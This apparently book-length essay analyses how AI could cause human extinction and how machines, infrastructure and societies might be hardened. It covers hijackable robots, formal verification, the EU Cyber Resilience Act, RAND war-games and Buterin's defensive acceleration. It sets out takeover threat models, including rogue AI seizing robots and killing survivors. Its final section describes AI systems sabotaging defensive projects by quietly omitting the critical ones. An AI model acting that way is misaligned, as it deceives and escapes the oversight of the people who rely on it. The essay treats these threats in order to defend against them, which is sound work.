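The most common warnings don't separate these roles. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), written after researchers at Anthropic spoke publicly about extinction risk, divides experts' fears into people using very powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Critch and Tsimerman use five categories, based on who, if anyone, meant to kill: nobody, a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. These cover every case by definition, and a case that fits more than one goes in the earliest on the list.

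| Who intends to kill | Their scenario | What the machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy, and solar panels replace crops | They run the economy without people, and nobody has seized them |
| States | Automated border defences escalate into a world war | Drones kill directly, under rules their owners set |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens | The company's own robots supply it and help it prepare |
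| Individuals | Groups who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in simulated worlds | The scenario doesn't specify |
| An AI | Two AI systems take over the internet and many robots, win a war, and later kill the survivors | Captured robots are part of the takeover, and purpose-built ones then replace human workers |

The order of the categories has some odd effects. If a terrorist told an AI to kill everyone, the case would be classed under individuals, even if the AI did all the work. If a state built a cyberweapon to kill its enemies and then lost control of it, all the deaths would count as the state's, because Critch and Tsimerman treat an intention to kill some people as covering everyone who dies as a result. A rogue AI that took over farmland for its own purposes, indifferent to whether people starved, would seem to belong in the first category. The classification is useful for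 deciding whose behaviour to change, but not for estimating how likely each route is, since there is one story for each category.

Only the last of the five stories centres on the seizure of existing machines, and even there the seizure doesn't cause the extinction. The two AI systems announce that they control many of the world's robots, but a large minority of people side with them, and the war that follows is between groups of humans. The survivors then live in comfort under AI rule. The AI systems kill them only after privately building a fleet of robots that can run an economy without human workers. Critch and Tsimerman reach the same order of events as the argument about robotic infrastructure, in which AI systems first take control, then stop depending on humans, and finally cause human extinction.

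For a rogue AI that intends to survive, the argument depends mostly on the third role, which today's machines are least able to fill. Industrial robots mostly weld, lift and pack under human supervision, and they can't keep a grid running or make a chip. The fifth premise is therefore weak for the machines of 2026. It is considerably stronger for a future in which robots do most physical work, because an AI that took over such an economy would need far less human labour to sustain itself.

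For human attackers, and for an AI that doesn't mind dying, the second role matters more. Existing machines could already greatly increase the number of deaths from another threat, but they would do little to help it reach the last survivors. This would change if companies built power stations, data centres and chip factories that could run for years, and repair one another, without workers on site.

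## Making machines harder to seize and easier to recover

Most of the robots that could keep a power station running without people don't exist yet, so their makers can still decide how easy they will be to take over. The pumps, cars and controllers already in service are harder to change. Defensive capacity is the means to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from attacks. For a single device, it can be as simple as a motor too weak to do much harm or a spare controller on a shelf. Different measures weaken different premises of the argument from reprogrammable machines:

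| Premise | Measures that weaken it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computers control many machines that can do physical harm | Specialised designs, and limits on speed, force and reach | Each machine does fewer jobs |
| Someone far away can change what the machines do | Signed updates, write-protection, one-way data links, verified software | Engineering work, slower repairs and more site visits |
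| One intrusion can reach many machines | Varied suppliers, separated networks | More products to maintain |
| AI could gain access faster than defenders could close it off | Physical barriers and verified software, which work without anyone having to react | Less convenience for the owner |
| Control of the machines could help to kill everyone | Manual operation, spare parts, rehearsed plans | Staff and stores that are idle most of the time |

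### Machines that can do less damage

Vermeer and colleagues recommend least functionality, a principle from computer security, because a hijacker gains only the abilities a machine already has. A designer starts with only the parts a robot needs for its job and has to justify each addition. A robot that carries trays down a corridor doesn't need hands, and one that follows a fixed route doesn't need chips powerful enough to run a large AI model. They also suggest a low top speed for cleaning and gardening robots and a limited grip for robots that lift elderly people.

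A limit on what a machine can do is harder to remove if it is in the hardware rather than the software. If code holds a robot to walking pace, anyone who can replace the code can remove the limit, but if the motor is too weak to go faster, someone has to visit the robot and fit a stronger one. Similarly, if a waterworks buys a pump that can add at most twice the usual dose of chlorine, a hijacker could make the water unpleasant but probably not dangerous. If it buys a much larger pump to have spare capacity, the town's safety depends on the code that limits the dose.

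Vermeer and colleagues place these limits within a "risk-management pyramid" of three layers. The base is safe design. For example, a robot should operate safely around people, and its software should steer it somewhere harmless, such as the side of a road, when it malfunctions. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities. Vermeer and colleagues would ban the sale of armed, generally capable robots to civilians. They would allow robot vacuum cleaners in most homes and offices with few rules, but keep them out of military command centres and the Oval Office, where the danger of spying far outweighs the labour saved.

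The main objection to wider bans is economic, and Vermeer and colleagues raise it themselves. Mobility, skilled hands and onboard computing make a robot useful to its owner as well as to a hijacker, so banning the combination would give up much of the benefit. They see few ways, if any, to restrict such combinations everywhere without harming a country's competitiveness. Bans would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to check very large numbers of robots and a manufacturer could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

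This objection is strong against a ban on general-purpose robots but weak against fitting a small motor to a machine that never needed a large one. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also published by RAND, questions the assumption that caution makes a country less competitive. He argues that what matters is the benefit of AI minus the damage it causes, so a country that adopts AI later but has fewer serious failures could overtake one that rushed. Jackson supports this with hypothetical scenarios, which give a reason to count the damage from accidents but don't show that restrictions do more good than harm.

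### Making code harder to replace

Many devices check a digital signature before they accept an update. The manufacturer uses a secret number, its private key, to compute a signature from the new code. The device checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the code if anyone has altered even one character. An intruder who lacks the private key therefore can't install a program by sending it to the device as an update.

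Anyone who steals a developer's private signing key can sign any code with it. Stuxnet's makers signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. A signature also shows only who approved the code, not whether it is safe, so a genuine update can still be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was in 2024.

Physical write-protection doesn't depend on keeping a secret. A switch on the device can cut the electrical connection needed to change its permanent memory, and while the connection is cut, no message from outside can alter the stored program. An intruder might still run hostile code in the device's temporary memory, but restarting the device would erase it. The physical key on a factory controller gives similar protection if it cuts the connection, but a software flaw could defeat a key that only sets the software to refuse new programs.

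Signatures and write-protection do little against harmful commands within a machine's normal range, such as a new set point for a well pump. A one-way data link can stop these too. One common design is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant and only a light detector at the control centre, so readings can leave the plant but nothing can travel back. Operators can still monitor the water level remotely, but someone has to drive to the pump house to change the pump's setting.

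Vermeer and colleagues would restrict robots' wireless reception to authorised sources. They would also forbid highly capable AI from writing or downloading a robot's control software unless a person authorises and supervises it. However, their possible rules would also require robots to carry several receivers, for signals that warn them away from refineries, let a person steer them out of danger, or shut them down. An attacker could try to imitate any of these signals. A forged warning might stop delivery robots across a district, but it couldn't make them attack anyone if the receiver couldn't change their programs.

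### Proving that software meets its specification

Testing can show that a program works in the cases someone tried. Suppose a controller reads two sensors, each with 65,536 possible values. Testing all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations at a thousand a second would take about 50 days. Most real controllers also remember earlier readings, so they have far too many cases to test them all.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. For example, a program might switch a pump off if the measured depth is four metres or more, and on otherwise. Its specification might be that it never orders the pump to run at those depths. For any such depth, the program's condition is true, so it switches the pump off. This argument covers every possible reading. The proof for a useful program may need many thousands of steps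 like this, so engineers use a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic.

The best-known trials were part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter, using verified components for its most important parts. DARPA then gave professional hackers the source code and six weeks to take control of the quadcopter, but they failed.

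In a later trial, Boeing installed a verified kernel called seL4 on a computer in the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can access. The engineers gave the attackers control of the part of the computer that handled the camera. The attackers could crash that part but couldn't break out of it to interfere with the flight. Most of the camera's software was unverified. Verifying the small kernel was enough to contain it, so engineers may be able to protect a machine's most dangerous functions without verifying all of its software.

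Cost has kept such proofs rare. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or roughly half a working day per line. At $200,000 a person-year, the proof would cost $4 million. A manufacturer that sold 100,000 devices would pay $40 per device, but one that sold 1,000 would pay $4,000 per device. Changing the code can also require new proof work, which discourages frequent updates.

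AI suits this work because a proof checker will reject a bad proof, whoever wrote it. In tests published in September 2025, ordinary language models had to write both a program and its proof for each of thousands of specifications. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, but on only 27 per cent in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the reasoning. The models available in late 2026 would probably do better. But most of these problems were short and self-contained, so the results are weak evidence about the cost of verifying a complete robot or factory controller. If, for illustration, AI cut the work on something like seL4 by nine-tenths, the manufacturer of 1,000 devices would pay $400 per device for verification.

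The specification also has to be right. If the pump's depth sensor sticks at three metres, the program in the example will keep the pump running until the tank overflows. The program will still meet its specification, because the engineers forgot to require anything about broken sensors. A verified controller could likewise open the wrong valve for an attacker with a stolen password, if the specification lets any engineer's password authorise the order.

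A proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let programs read data they should not have been able to access, even when the software was correct. Verification is even harder for a robot run by a large AI model, because nobody has a precise specification for folding laundry without ever hurting anyone. Engineers could instead verify a small program that limits the motors regardless of the model's commands. A limit on grip strength would prevent some injuries, but the robot could still cause harm with little force, for example by opening a gas valve.

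### The channel that carries repairs can carry attacks

Manufacturers need to be able to change a device's software to repair it, but attackers can use the same access to seize it. Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 controllers in service, with ages spread evenly over a 15-year working life. It can send an update to all of them in one night, or employ 200 technicians who each visit five controllers a day. An attacker takes over the manufacturer's update system, and the manufacturer notices after five working days.

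| How the controllers get new software | Time to repair a newly discovered flaw | Controllers the attacker can rewrite in five days |
|---|---|---|
| They can't | Up to 15 years, when the last one wears out | None through updates |
| Remotely | One night | 100,000 |
| From a technician on site | 100 working days | 5,000 |

Relying on technicians slows the attack as much as the repair. If each technician costs $1,000 a day, one round of visits costs $20 million, so the maker will want few rounds. A technician can also carry hostile code into an isolated plant without knowing it. The code could lie dormant until a set date, by which time the technicians might have installed it on every controller.

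Software that can't be changed is safest in a simple device that has no network connection and runs code that engineers have verified. It is a poor choice for a complicated networked machine, because anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it for as long as the machine lasts. Remote updating suits machines that have many flaws and can do little damage, such as vacuum cleaners. It is most dangerous where hijacking a whole fleet at once would do far more harm than hijacking the same number of machines one at a time. Losing 100 cars to hackers every year averages the same as losing 100,000 in one night once in a thousand years, but emergency services could cope with the first and perhaps not the second.

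Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots might receive updates only while stationary and plugged into an authorised charging station. Robots need to charge, so they would get urgent patches fairly soon. A faulty update wouldn't take effect while a robot was moving, and someone nearby couldn't send hostile code by radio. The rule would do much less against an intruder inside the manufacturer. If the charging stations fetch their software over the internet, the intruder's code could reach most of the fleet by the next charge.

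Engineers can reduce the conflict by dividing the device. A small core that nobody can rewrite remotely enforces the most important limits, such as a maximum pressure, while the rest of the software accepts remote updates. The maker can also release each update to 1 per cent of the fleet first and wait, which would catch a faulty update but not one that stays dormant until later. Requiring signatures from two independent organisations would force an attacker to deceive or break into both. These measures cost far less than sending technicians everywhere, but a mistake in the fixed core may require replacing the hardware.

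### Keeping one intrusion from spreading

If a country buys all its pump controllers from one supplier, one stolen key or shared flaw may expose all of them. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised in this way over some period. With one supplier, the country has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of every pump. If it buys equally from four suppliers whose failures are independent, it has a 34 per cent chance of losing at least a quarter of its pumps, but only a one in 10,000 chance of losing them all. The average loss is the same in both cases. Using several suppliers makes small disasters more common but a very large one much rarer, which is worthwhile if the aim is to prevent catastrophe.

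The four suppliers may not be as independent as they look, since they could all buy the same chip or build on the same free component, such as Log4j. A verified kernel could create the same problem if every manufacturer adopted it, because one wrong assumption about the hardware would then affect them all. Variety also makes more work for the utility, which has to learn four systems and watch for four sets of patches. A small waterworks with two technicians might be safer with one system they understand well.

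Separating networks also limits spread. A utility can keep its pump controllers on a network with no route to the office computers, and divide that network so that one pump house can't send commands to another. An employee who opens a malicious email then exposes the office computers but not the pumps. The separation tends to erode because people add connections to make their work easier, such as temporary access for a contractor or a link to a new monitoring service. For mobile robots, Vermeer and colleagues propose keep-out zones around vulnerable sites and people as a physical equivalent.

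### Recovering after an attack

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, however good their safety devices are. Failures interact in ways nobody foresaw, and there is too little time or spare capacity to correct them. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, because companies are adding fast, unpredictable software to systems already prone to them. If he is right, owners need to be able to recover from failures that barriers can't prevent.

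A water tank provides slack because a town can draw on it while its pumps are down. Suppose 20 towns each have a tank that holds a day's supply, and one crew can restart a town's pumps by hand in two hours. If an attack stops every pump at once, the crew can restart the pumps in only 12 towns before the tanks empty, even working around the clock and ignoring travel time. A second crew would be enough to keep the other eight from running out of water. But both crews would have little to do in an ordinary year, so a utility under pressure to cut costs has a reason to get rid of them.

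Owners need spare parts when an attack destroys equipment or ruins its memory beyond repair. A replacement controller may arrive the next day, but a large power transformer can take more than a year to build. Spares are cheaper to share when everyone uses the same model, so using a variety of models to limit an attack can slow recovery. If the hardware survives, owners can restore a clean copy of the software, provided they kept the copy where the intruder couldn't change it. The restored software will still have its original flaws, so the owner should disconnect the machine until a patch is ready.

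Manual operation and spare parts would protect people most if an attacker used machines to worsen another disaster, such as a pandemic. They would help less against an AI that already ran a largely automated economy, because few people could still operate the equipment.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how officials might respond if such an attack began. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with different participants. They played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

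In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through machines worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

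The participants wanted to prepare for war if China was attacking, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The government could hardly do both, so some participants looked for steps that would be useful in either case, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

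Many participants thought current American capabilities were insufficient to deal with the attack described, and that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible by the second turn. Participants in every run wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down. Foreign companies had made many of the robots. The infrastructure might be too compromised to repair, and participants in one run pointed out that the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate a response might also be compromised.

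Smith and colleagues report three priorities from the exercises:

- the ability to analyse an AI system and a cyberattack quickly, including who was behind it, probably with help from AI companies
- more resilient infrastructure, with secure communications and backup systems
- a detailed plan, made in advance, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines

The plan to shut machines down raises the same problem as remote updates. If the government could stop every robot in the country with one command, an attacker who captured that command could too. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines. These would still work if the software was compromised, but someone would have to be at each machine to use them. Participants disagreed about asking the public to help. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that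 people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

These exercises are better evidence about gaps in planning than about the chance of such an attack. The scenario assumed that the AI had spread across the world before anyone identified it, which largely explains why the participants found it so hard to stop. But they would also have lacked a list of vulnerable machines in a much milder crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in exercises where officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France responded to criminals misusing a fictional AI model. Their national agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. The officials also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national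 crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition for selling most connected products in the EU. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Manufacturers must then sell products without known exploitable flaws and protect them against unauthorised access. They must also fix flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

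The Act supports remote repair by requiring products, where applicable, to install security updates automatically by default, although users can postpone them or opt out. Manufacturers must distribute these updates securely. To help with recovery, products must generally let owners reset them to their original state. Manufacturers must also list the software components in each product, which can help limit the spread of an attack, and national authorities can request the lists to study how far the EU depends on particular components. But the lists need to cover only the top level of components, and a shared flaw may be several levels down.

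Under the part of the Act already in force, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. This duty also covers products sold years ago, though a manufacturer may not know who still has them. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn’t stop for weekends* (2026), the head of a compliance company worries about software that a customer installed in 2021 and never touched again.

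Jones notes in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the engineers who write a warning about a flaw are often also working on the patch, so owners may hear of the flaw before they can fix it. They would then have to isolate the affected machines, which requires knowing where those machines are. The point is sound, although Jones works for a company that sells software for finding them.

The Act exempts some of the machines that matter most. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* lists motor vehicles, aviation products, medical devices and defence equipment among the exemptions. Cars have separate approval rules, but the Act won't protect a fleet of self-driving cars. Manufacturers can assess most ordinary products for compliance themselves. Makers of some more sensitive products can do so only if they follow approved standards, and Mondaq's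 *Countdown To Compliance* reported in autumn 2026 that these were not yet available.

The United Kingdom has had a narrower law for consumer products since 29 April 2024. It bans universal default passwords and requires manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. Unlike the EU's Act, it sets no minimum period for those updates. It covers home cameras but not the controllers at a waterworks, although default passwords are a serious weakness in industrial equipment too. A wider Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before the House of Lords in November 2026, according to Jones.

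### How slowly the stock changes

Products sold in the EU before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Act's requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. Suppose, optimistically, that every machine sold after that date is secure. If machines last 15 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, secure ones will make up a third of those in use by the end of 2032 and two-thirds by the end of 2037. The last insecure machines will stay in use until the end of 2042.

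If the number of machines has long grown by 9 per cent a year, as the number of industrial robots did in 2025, secure models make up almost half of the stock after five years, compared with a third if the stock is constant. But about 80 per cent of the original insecure machines are still running, compared with two-thirds in a constant stock, because more of them were fairly new at the start. An attacker who wants to seize a certain number of machines will therefore find more insecure ones still available.

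If a third of a country's machines are secure, how well the country is protected depends on what the machines do. Suppose each site has three machines and the secure ones are spread at random. If one working pump can keep a town supplied, the town needs only one secure pump, and about 70 per cent of towns have at least one. If one hijacked machine can release a cloud of chlorine, all three must be secure, which is the case at only about 4 per cent of sites.

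Owners could do better by replacing the most dangerous machines first. If a tenth of the stock could cause most of the harm, a year and a half of normal purchases would be enough to replace that tenth. To do this, a government would need the list of exposed machines that the officials in the exercises lacked, and would probably have to pay owners to scrap equipment that still worked.

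## Building defence faster than offence, and the limits of that strategy

Hardening machines can't stop a pathogen once someone has released it, or stop an attacker from deceiving the people who guard a weapon. Bostrom (2019) recommends a broader approach, differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. If fast vaccines arrive ten years before cheap tools for designing pathogens, people have ten years to prepare, whereas if the vaccines arrive ten years after, people are exposed for that long.

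Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making nuclear weapons easier to build. He would be cautious about speeding up machines that synthesise DNA, and would fund monitoring of disease outbreaks and detection of secret weapons programmes. *Differential technology development*, a working paper from Oxford, also recommends developing safer substitutes and cites a precedent in climate policy, where governments have helped low-emission energy advance ahead of more polluting sources. This approach requires funders to foresee which technologies will be dangerous and to change when they arrive, and they can't always do either.

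### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed his own version in 2023 and called it defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". The name is a reply to "effective accelerationists", who want technology in general to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of their enthusiasm and thinks delay has enormous costs, but he cares about direction as well as speed. The ozone layer is recovering, he argues, because governments agreed to protect it, and the market would not have done this by itself. He distinguishes four kinds of defence:

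| Kind of defence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Local production of food and energy, and satellite internet that works when other networks fail |
| Biological | Clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, fast vaccines |
| Cyber, where people easily agree on who the attacker is | Secure chips in phones, and software that confines each program to its own area |
| Information, where they often don't agree | Notes that correct a social media post if people of opposing views find them helpful |

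Buterin considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated of the physical defences. He expects that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation, so equipment that lets a town feed itself could save more people than many weapons would. Such equipment would also be of little use to an attacker.

The "d" in d/acc also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that where attack is easy, people are likely to fight until the strongest group rules the rest. He therefore wants tools that people can use without giving a central authority more power. But *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) expects cheap defences to come mostly from technology giants, as spam filters did, or from non-profit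 organisations. Relying on the giants makes customers more dependent on them and concentrates data and power. Buterin would counter this with public funding for open-source projects, although he acknowledges that the leading projects in most of the fields he discusses, including vaccines, are proprietary.

### Liability and a pause button

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that AI might surpass people before anyone finished building these defences. His 2025 essay therefore adds two emergency measures.

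One proposal is legal liability for the users of AI and the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. Buterin suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. A company with a million delivery robots would then have a financial reason to make them hard to hijack. But a small waterworks couldn't pay for a national disaster, and no court would be left to award damages after an extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst outcomes. Liability could still work indirectly if insurers refused to cover owners with poor security. Buterin concedes that it does little about armed forces, which he considers the likeliest source of an AI catastrophe.

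If liability weren't enough, he would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. To keep working, industrial AI chips would need a digital signature every week from each of three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. Consumer devices would be unaffected.

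If there were 300 million AI copies, as Karnofsky estimates, a 99 per cent cut in computing power would leave enough for three million, which is still a large workforce but much easier to oppose. However, chips sold before the scheme began would lack the mechanism, and anyone who took control of one of the three signing bodies could switch off the world's AI, including the AI that people were using for defence. Buterin calls both measures temporary because he expects that a task needing a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

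### Buterin's response to AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the few survivors.

Buterin replied three months later in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

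He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers could use AI to find the flaws in critical software before releasing it, and people could carry a personal AI that warned them when another AI was manipulating them. It would take too long for everyone to adopt one, but he thinks it might be enough at first if politicians, civil servants and some company staff did. He supports the hacking argument partly with a graph of falling error rates in well-made software, but the graph is weak evidence because an AI research tool compiled the figures.

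Buterin's case depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the attacking AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to disable all their defences at once by hacking, and it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody tries to resist. Even then, he doesn't expect humans to win outright, but he argues that a high chance of its attack partly failing might deter an AI that was already powerful and had something to lose.

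Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that such defences might prevent a sudden defeat but doubts that they would win the war that followed. France might protect its electricity grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built by American and Chinese industry. The survivors would live under an AI that could kill them later. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger against quick extinction than against permanent loss of control.

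### Clean air, early detection and fast vaccines

Protection against pandemics is the most developed example of defence outside computing. Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If countermeasures keep the number below one, an outbreak dies out.

Buterin guesses that filtering, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold. Rapid tests that prompt infected people to isolate might cut it threefold, and modestly boosting the immune system in the airways might cut it 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, within his stated range of 10 to 20. His estimates don't come from trials.

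They also assume that nearly everyone is covered. If each measure instead reaches only half the transmission it could affect, and the gaps are independent, clean air reduces spread by a factor of 1.6 rather than four, and the three measures together reduce it by a factor of about 2.9. The table applies both factors to approximate reproduction numbers for three real diseases.

| Disease | No countermeasures | Buterin's estimates, full coverage | Half coverage |
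|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza of 1918 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Original strain of Covid-19 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Measles | 15 | 0.8 | 5 |

If every building installed the equipment, even measles would stop spreading. If only half did, the 1918 influenza would stop spreading and Covid's growth would roughly halt, but measles would still spread fast. An engineered pathogen might spread as easily as measles, so the number of buildings that install the equipment matters as much as how good it is.

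Slower spread also makes vaccines more useful. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first vaccines to complete large trials reached the public about eleven months later. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, aims to cut that time to 100 days. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 days allow for twenty rounds. If each case infects 1.5 people, one initial case leads to about 3,300 new cases in the twentieth round. If each infects three, the same calculation gives 3.5 billion, though the disease would already be running out of people to infect. A 100-day vaccine might contain the slower outbreak but would come too late for most people in the faster one.

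Early detection gives people more time to respond. Standard PCR tests can find only known genetic sequences. Buterin favours devices that sequence whatever genetic material is in the air or sewage, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone felt ill. This measure would do most to prevent extinction, because isolated communities need a warning more than they need air filters.

These tools wouldn't work against every disease. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) points out that Covid would have been far worse if it had spread through water like cholera, persisted in the environment like anthrax, or, like HIV, stayed contagious for years without symptoms. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and air filters would be useless against contaminated water. Buterin's estimates also leave out two threats in *AI 2027*: mosquito-sized killer drones, and mirror life, artificial bacteria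 whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones and which immune systems might fail to recognise.

### Defensive tools that help attackers

Some protective technologies make attack easier. A DNA synthesis machine can help a laboratory make a vaccine or a pathogen, and missile defences can let their owner attack without fearing retaliation. Even the expectation of better defences may be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading military power might strike first if it expected rivals to develop defences that would end its advantage.

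Buterin answers the objection by favouring tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. He admits that some technologies will be hard to classify and that their roles may change over time. This reply works well for air filters, food stores and hand-operated pumps, but less well for anything that reveals how to make a weapon or find a software flaw. Sharing the safer tools widely would also reduce the temptation to strike first, since a vaccine that everyone has gives no country an advantage. The objection therefore leaves fewer technologies worth accelerating, but much of the strategy still holds.

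### Areas where defence may lose whatever anyone spends

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, worries that AI may be inherently bad for defence in at least one area, the manipulation of people. An attacker can have an AI try many messages and learn which ones work, but a defender has to teach an AI to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and nobody has a reliable way to score its answers. Wei Dai also fears that AI favours centralisation, because copies of one system can coordinate so easily that a single owner could run much more of the economy.

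*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a broader reason for pessimism, similar to the single-domain argument: defences would have to block every weapon of mass destruction to contain both misuse and loss of control. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that leading developers could use their stronger models to counter others' weaker ones, but that this may fail where the technology greatly favours attack.

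Defence spending need not grow exponentially as threats multiply if it goes to measures that work against many threats. The same air filter removes two different viruses, and the same food store helps after either outbreak. Some critics make the stronger claim that spending must grow exponentially, because it is much cheaper to release two pandemics at once than to prepare for both. This is more plausible for vaccines, since each pathogen may need its own.

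Buterin has replied that strong defences in some domains can compensate for weak ones in others. Cannon defeated castles, for example, but it isn't clear that this made warfare as a whole favour attack. When he made this point in an interview, a reader asked how secure computers could compensate for a dangerous pathogen. They can only if the attack has to pass through a computer. If an AI can't hack a laboratory's equipment, it has to persuade someone who works there, which gives people a chance to notice. Secure computers don't help once the pathogen is spreading. Bostrom accepts this kind of limit on his own proposal, differential development, which can't help on its own if destruction keeps its advantage even after both sides have developed every relevant technology.

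### Too little time

Refitting buildings takes years, and powerful AI may arrive sooner. Buterin's critics suggested in 2024 that AI might match people within three years and far exceed them in another three. His response to *AI 2027* cites a trend of the length of tasks that AI can do alone doubling about every seven months. AISI has since estimated a faster pace for hacking tasks, so defenders may have less time than he expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts that people would use the time well anyway. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began encouraging them. He adds that Covid did not lead to massive investment in preventing the next pandemic.

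One reply is that new weapons are usually difficult to make at first. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the atomic bomb project employed about one in a thousand American workers at its peak. New science tends to need large, well-funded teams at first, and those teams could build defences before the weapon became cheap enough for a small group to make. This pattern is reassuring about most terrorists, but it may fail if AI can do the work of a large team, and it gives little reassurance about the AI itself.

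Another reply is that attackers also have to build things. Tom Davidson, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argues that large physical projects take years, so a friendly AI six months behind could still prepare in time. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too far behind when AI is improving so fast. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

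Davidson's argument is stronger for an AI that must first build an army of robots than for one that can use existing machines or a pathogen, which require far less construction. Defences also differ in how much construction they require, and the least ambitious ones have the best chance of being ready. For example, a city can store food this year, but a wearable device that prints medicines may never exist.

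### When the attacker runs the defences

By the time AI could kill everyone, AI systems might also be designing the vaccines, writing the security software and flying the police drones. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns to make these systems loyal, and the most capable ones work together. The commenter abramdemski argues that they could fail to produce any defence that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Kokotajlo thinks they could avoid suspicion by running many impressive protective projects and leaving out the few that would stop them, and that their owners wouldn't agree that the omission was sinister.

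Davidson is more hopeful. He suggests that a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. Davidson doubts that a company would make this much effort. Kokotajlo expects that most staff would trust the AI, though he concedes that the outcome would be different if the whole company were suspicious.

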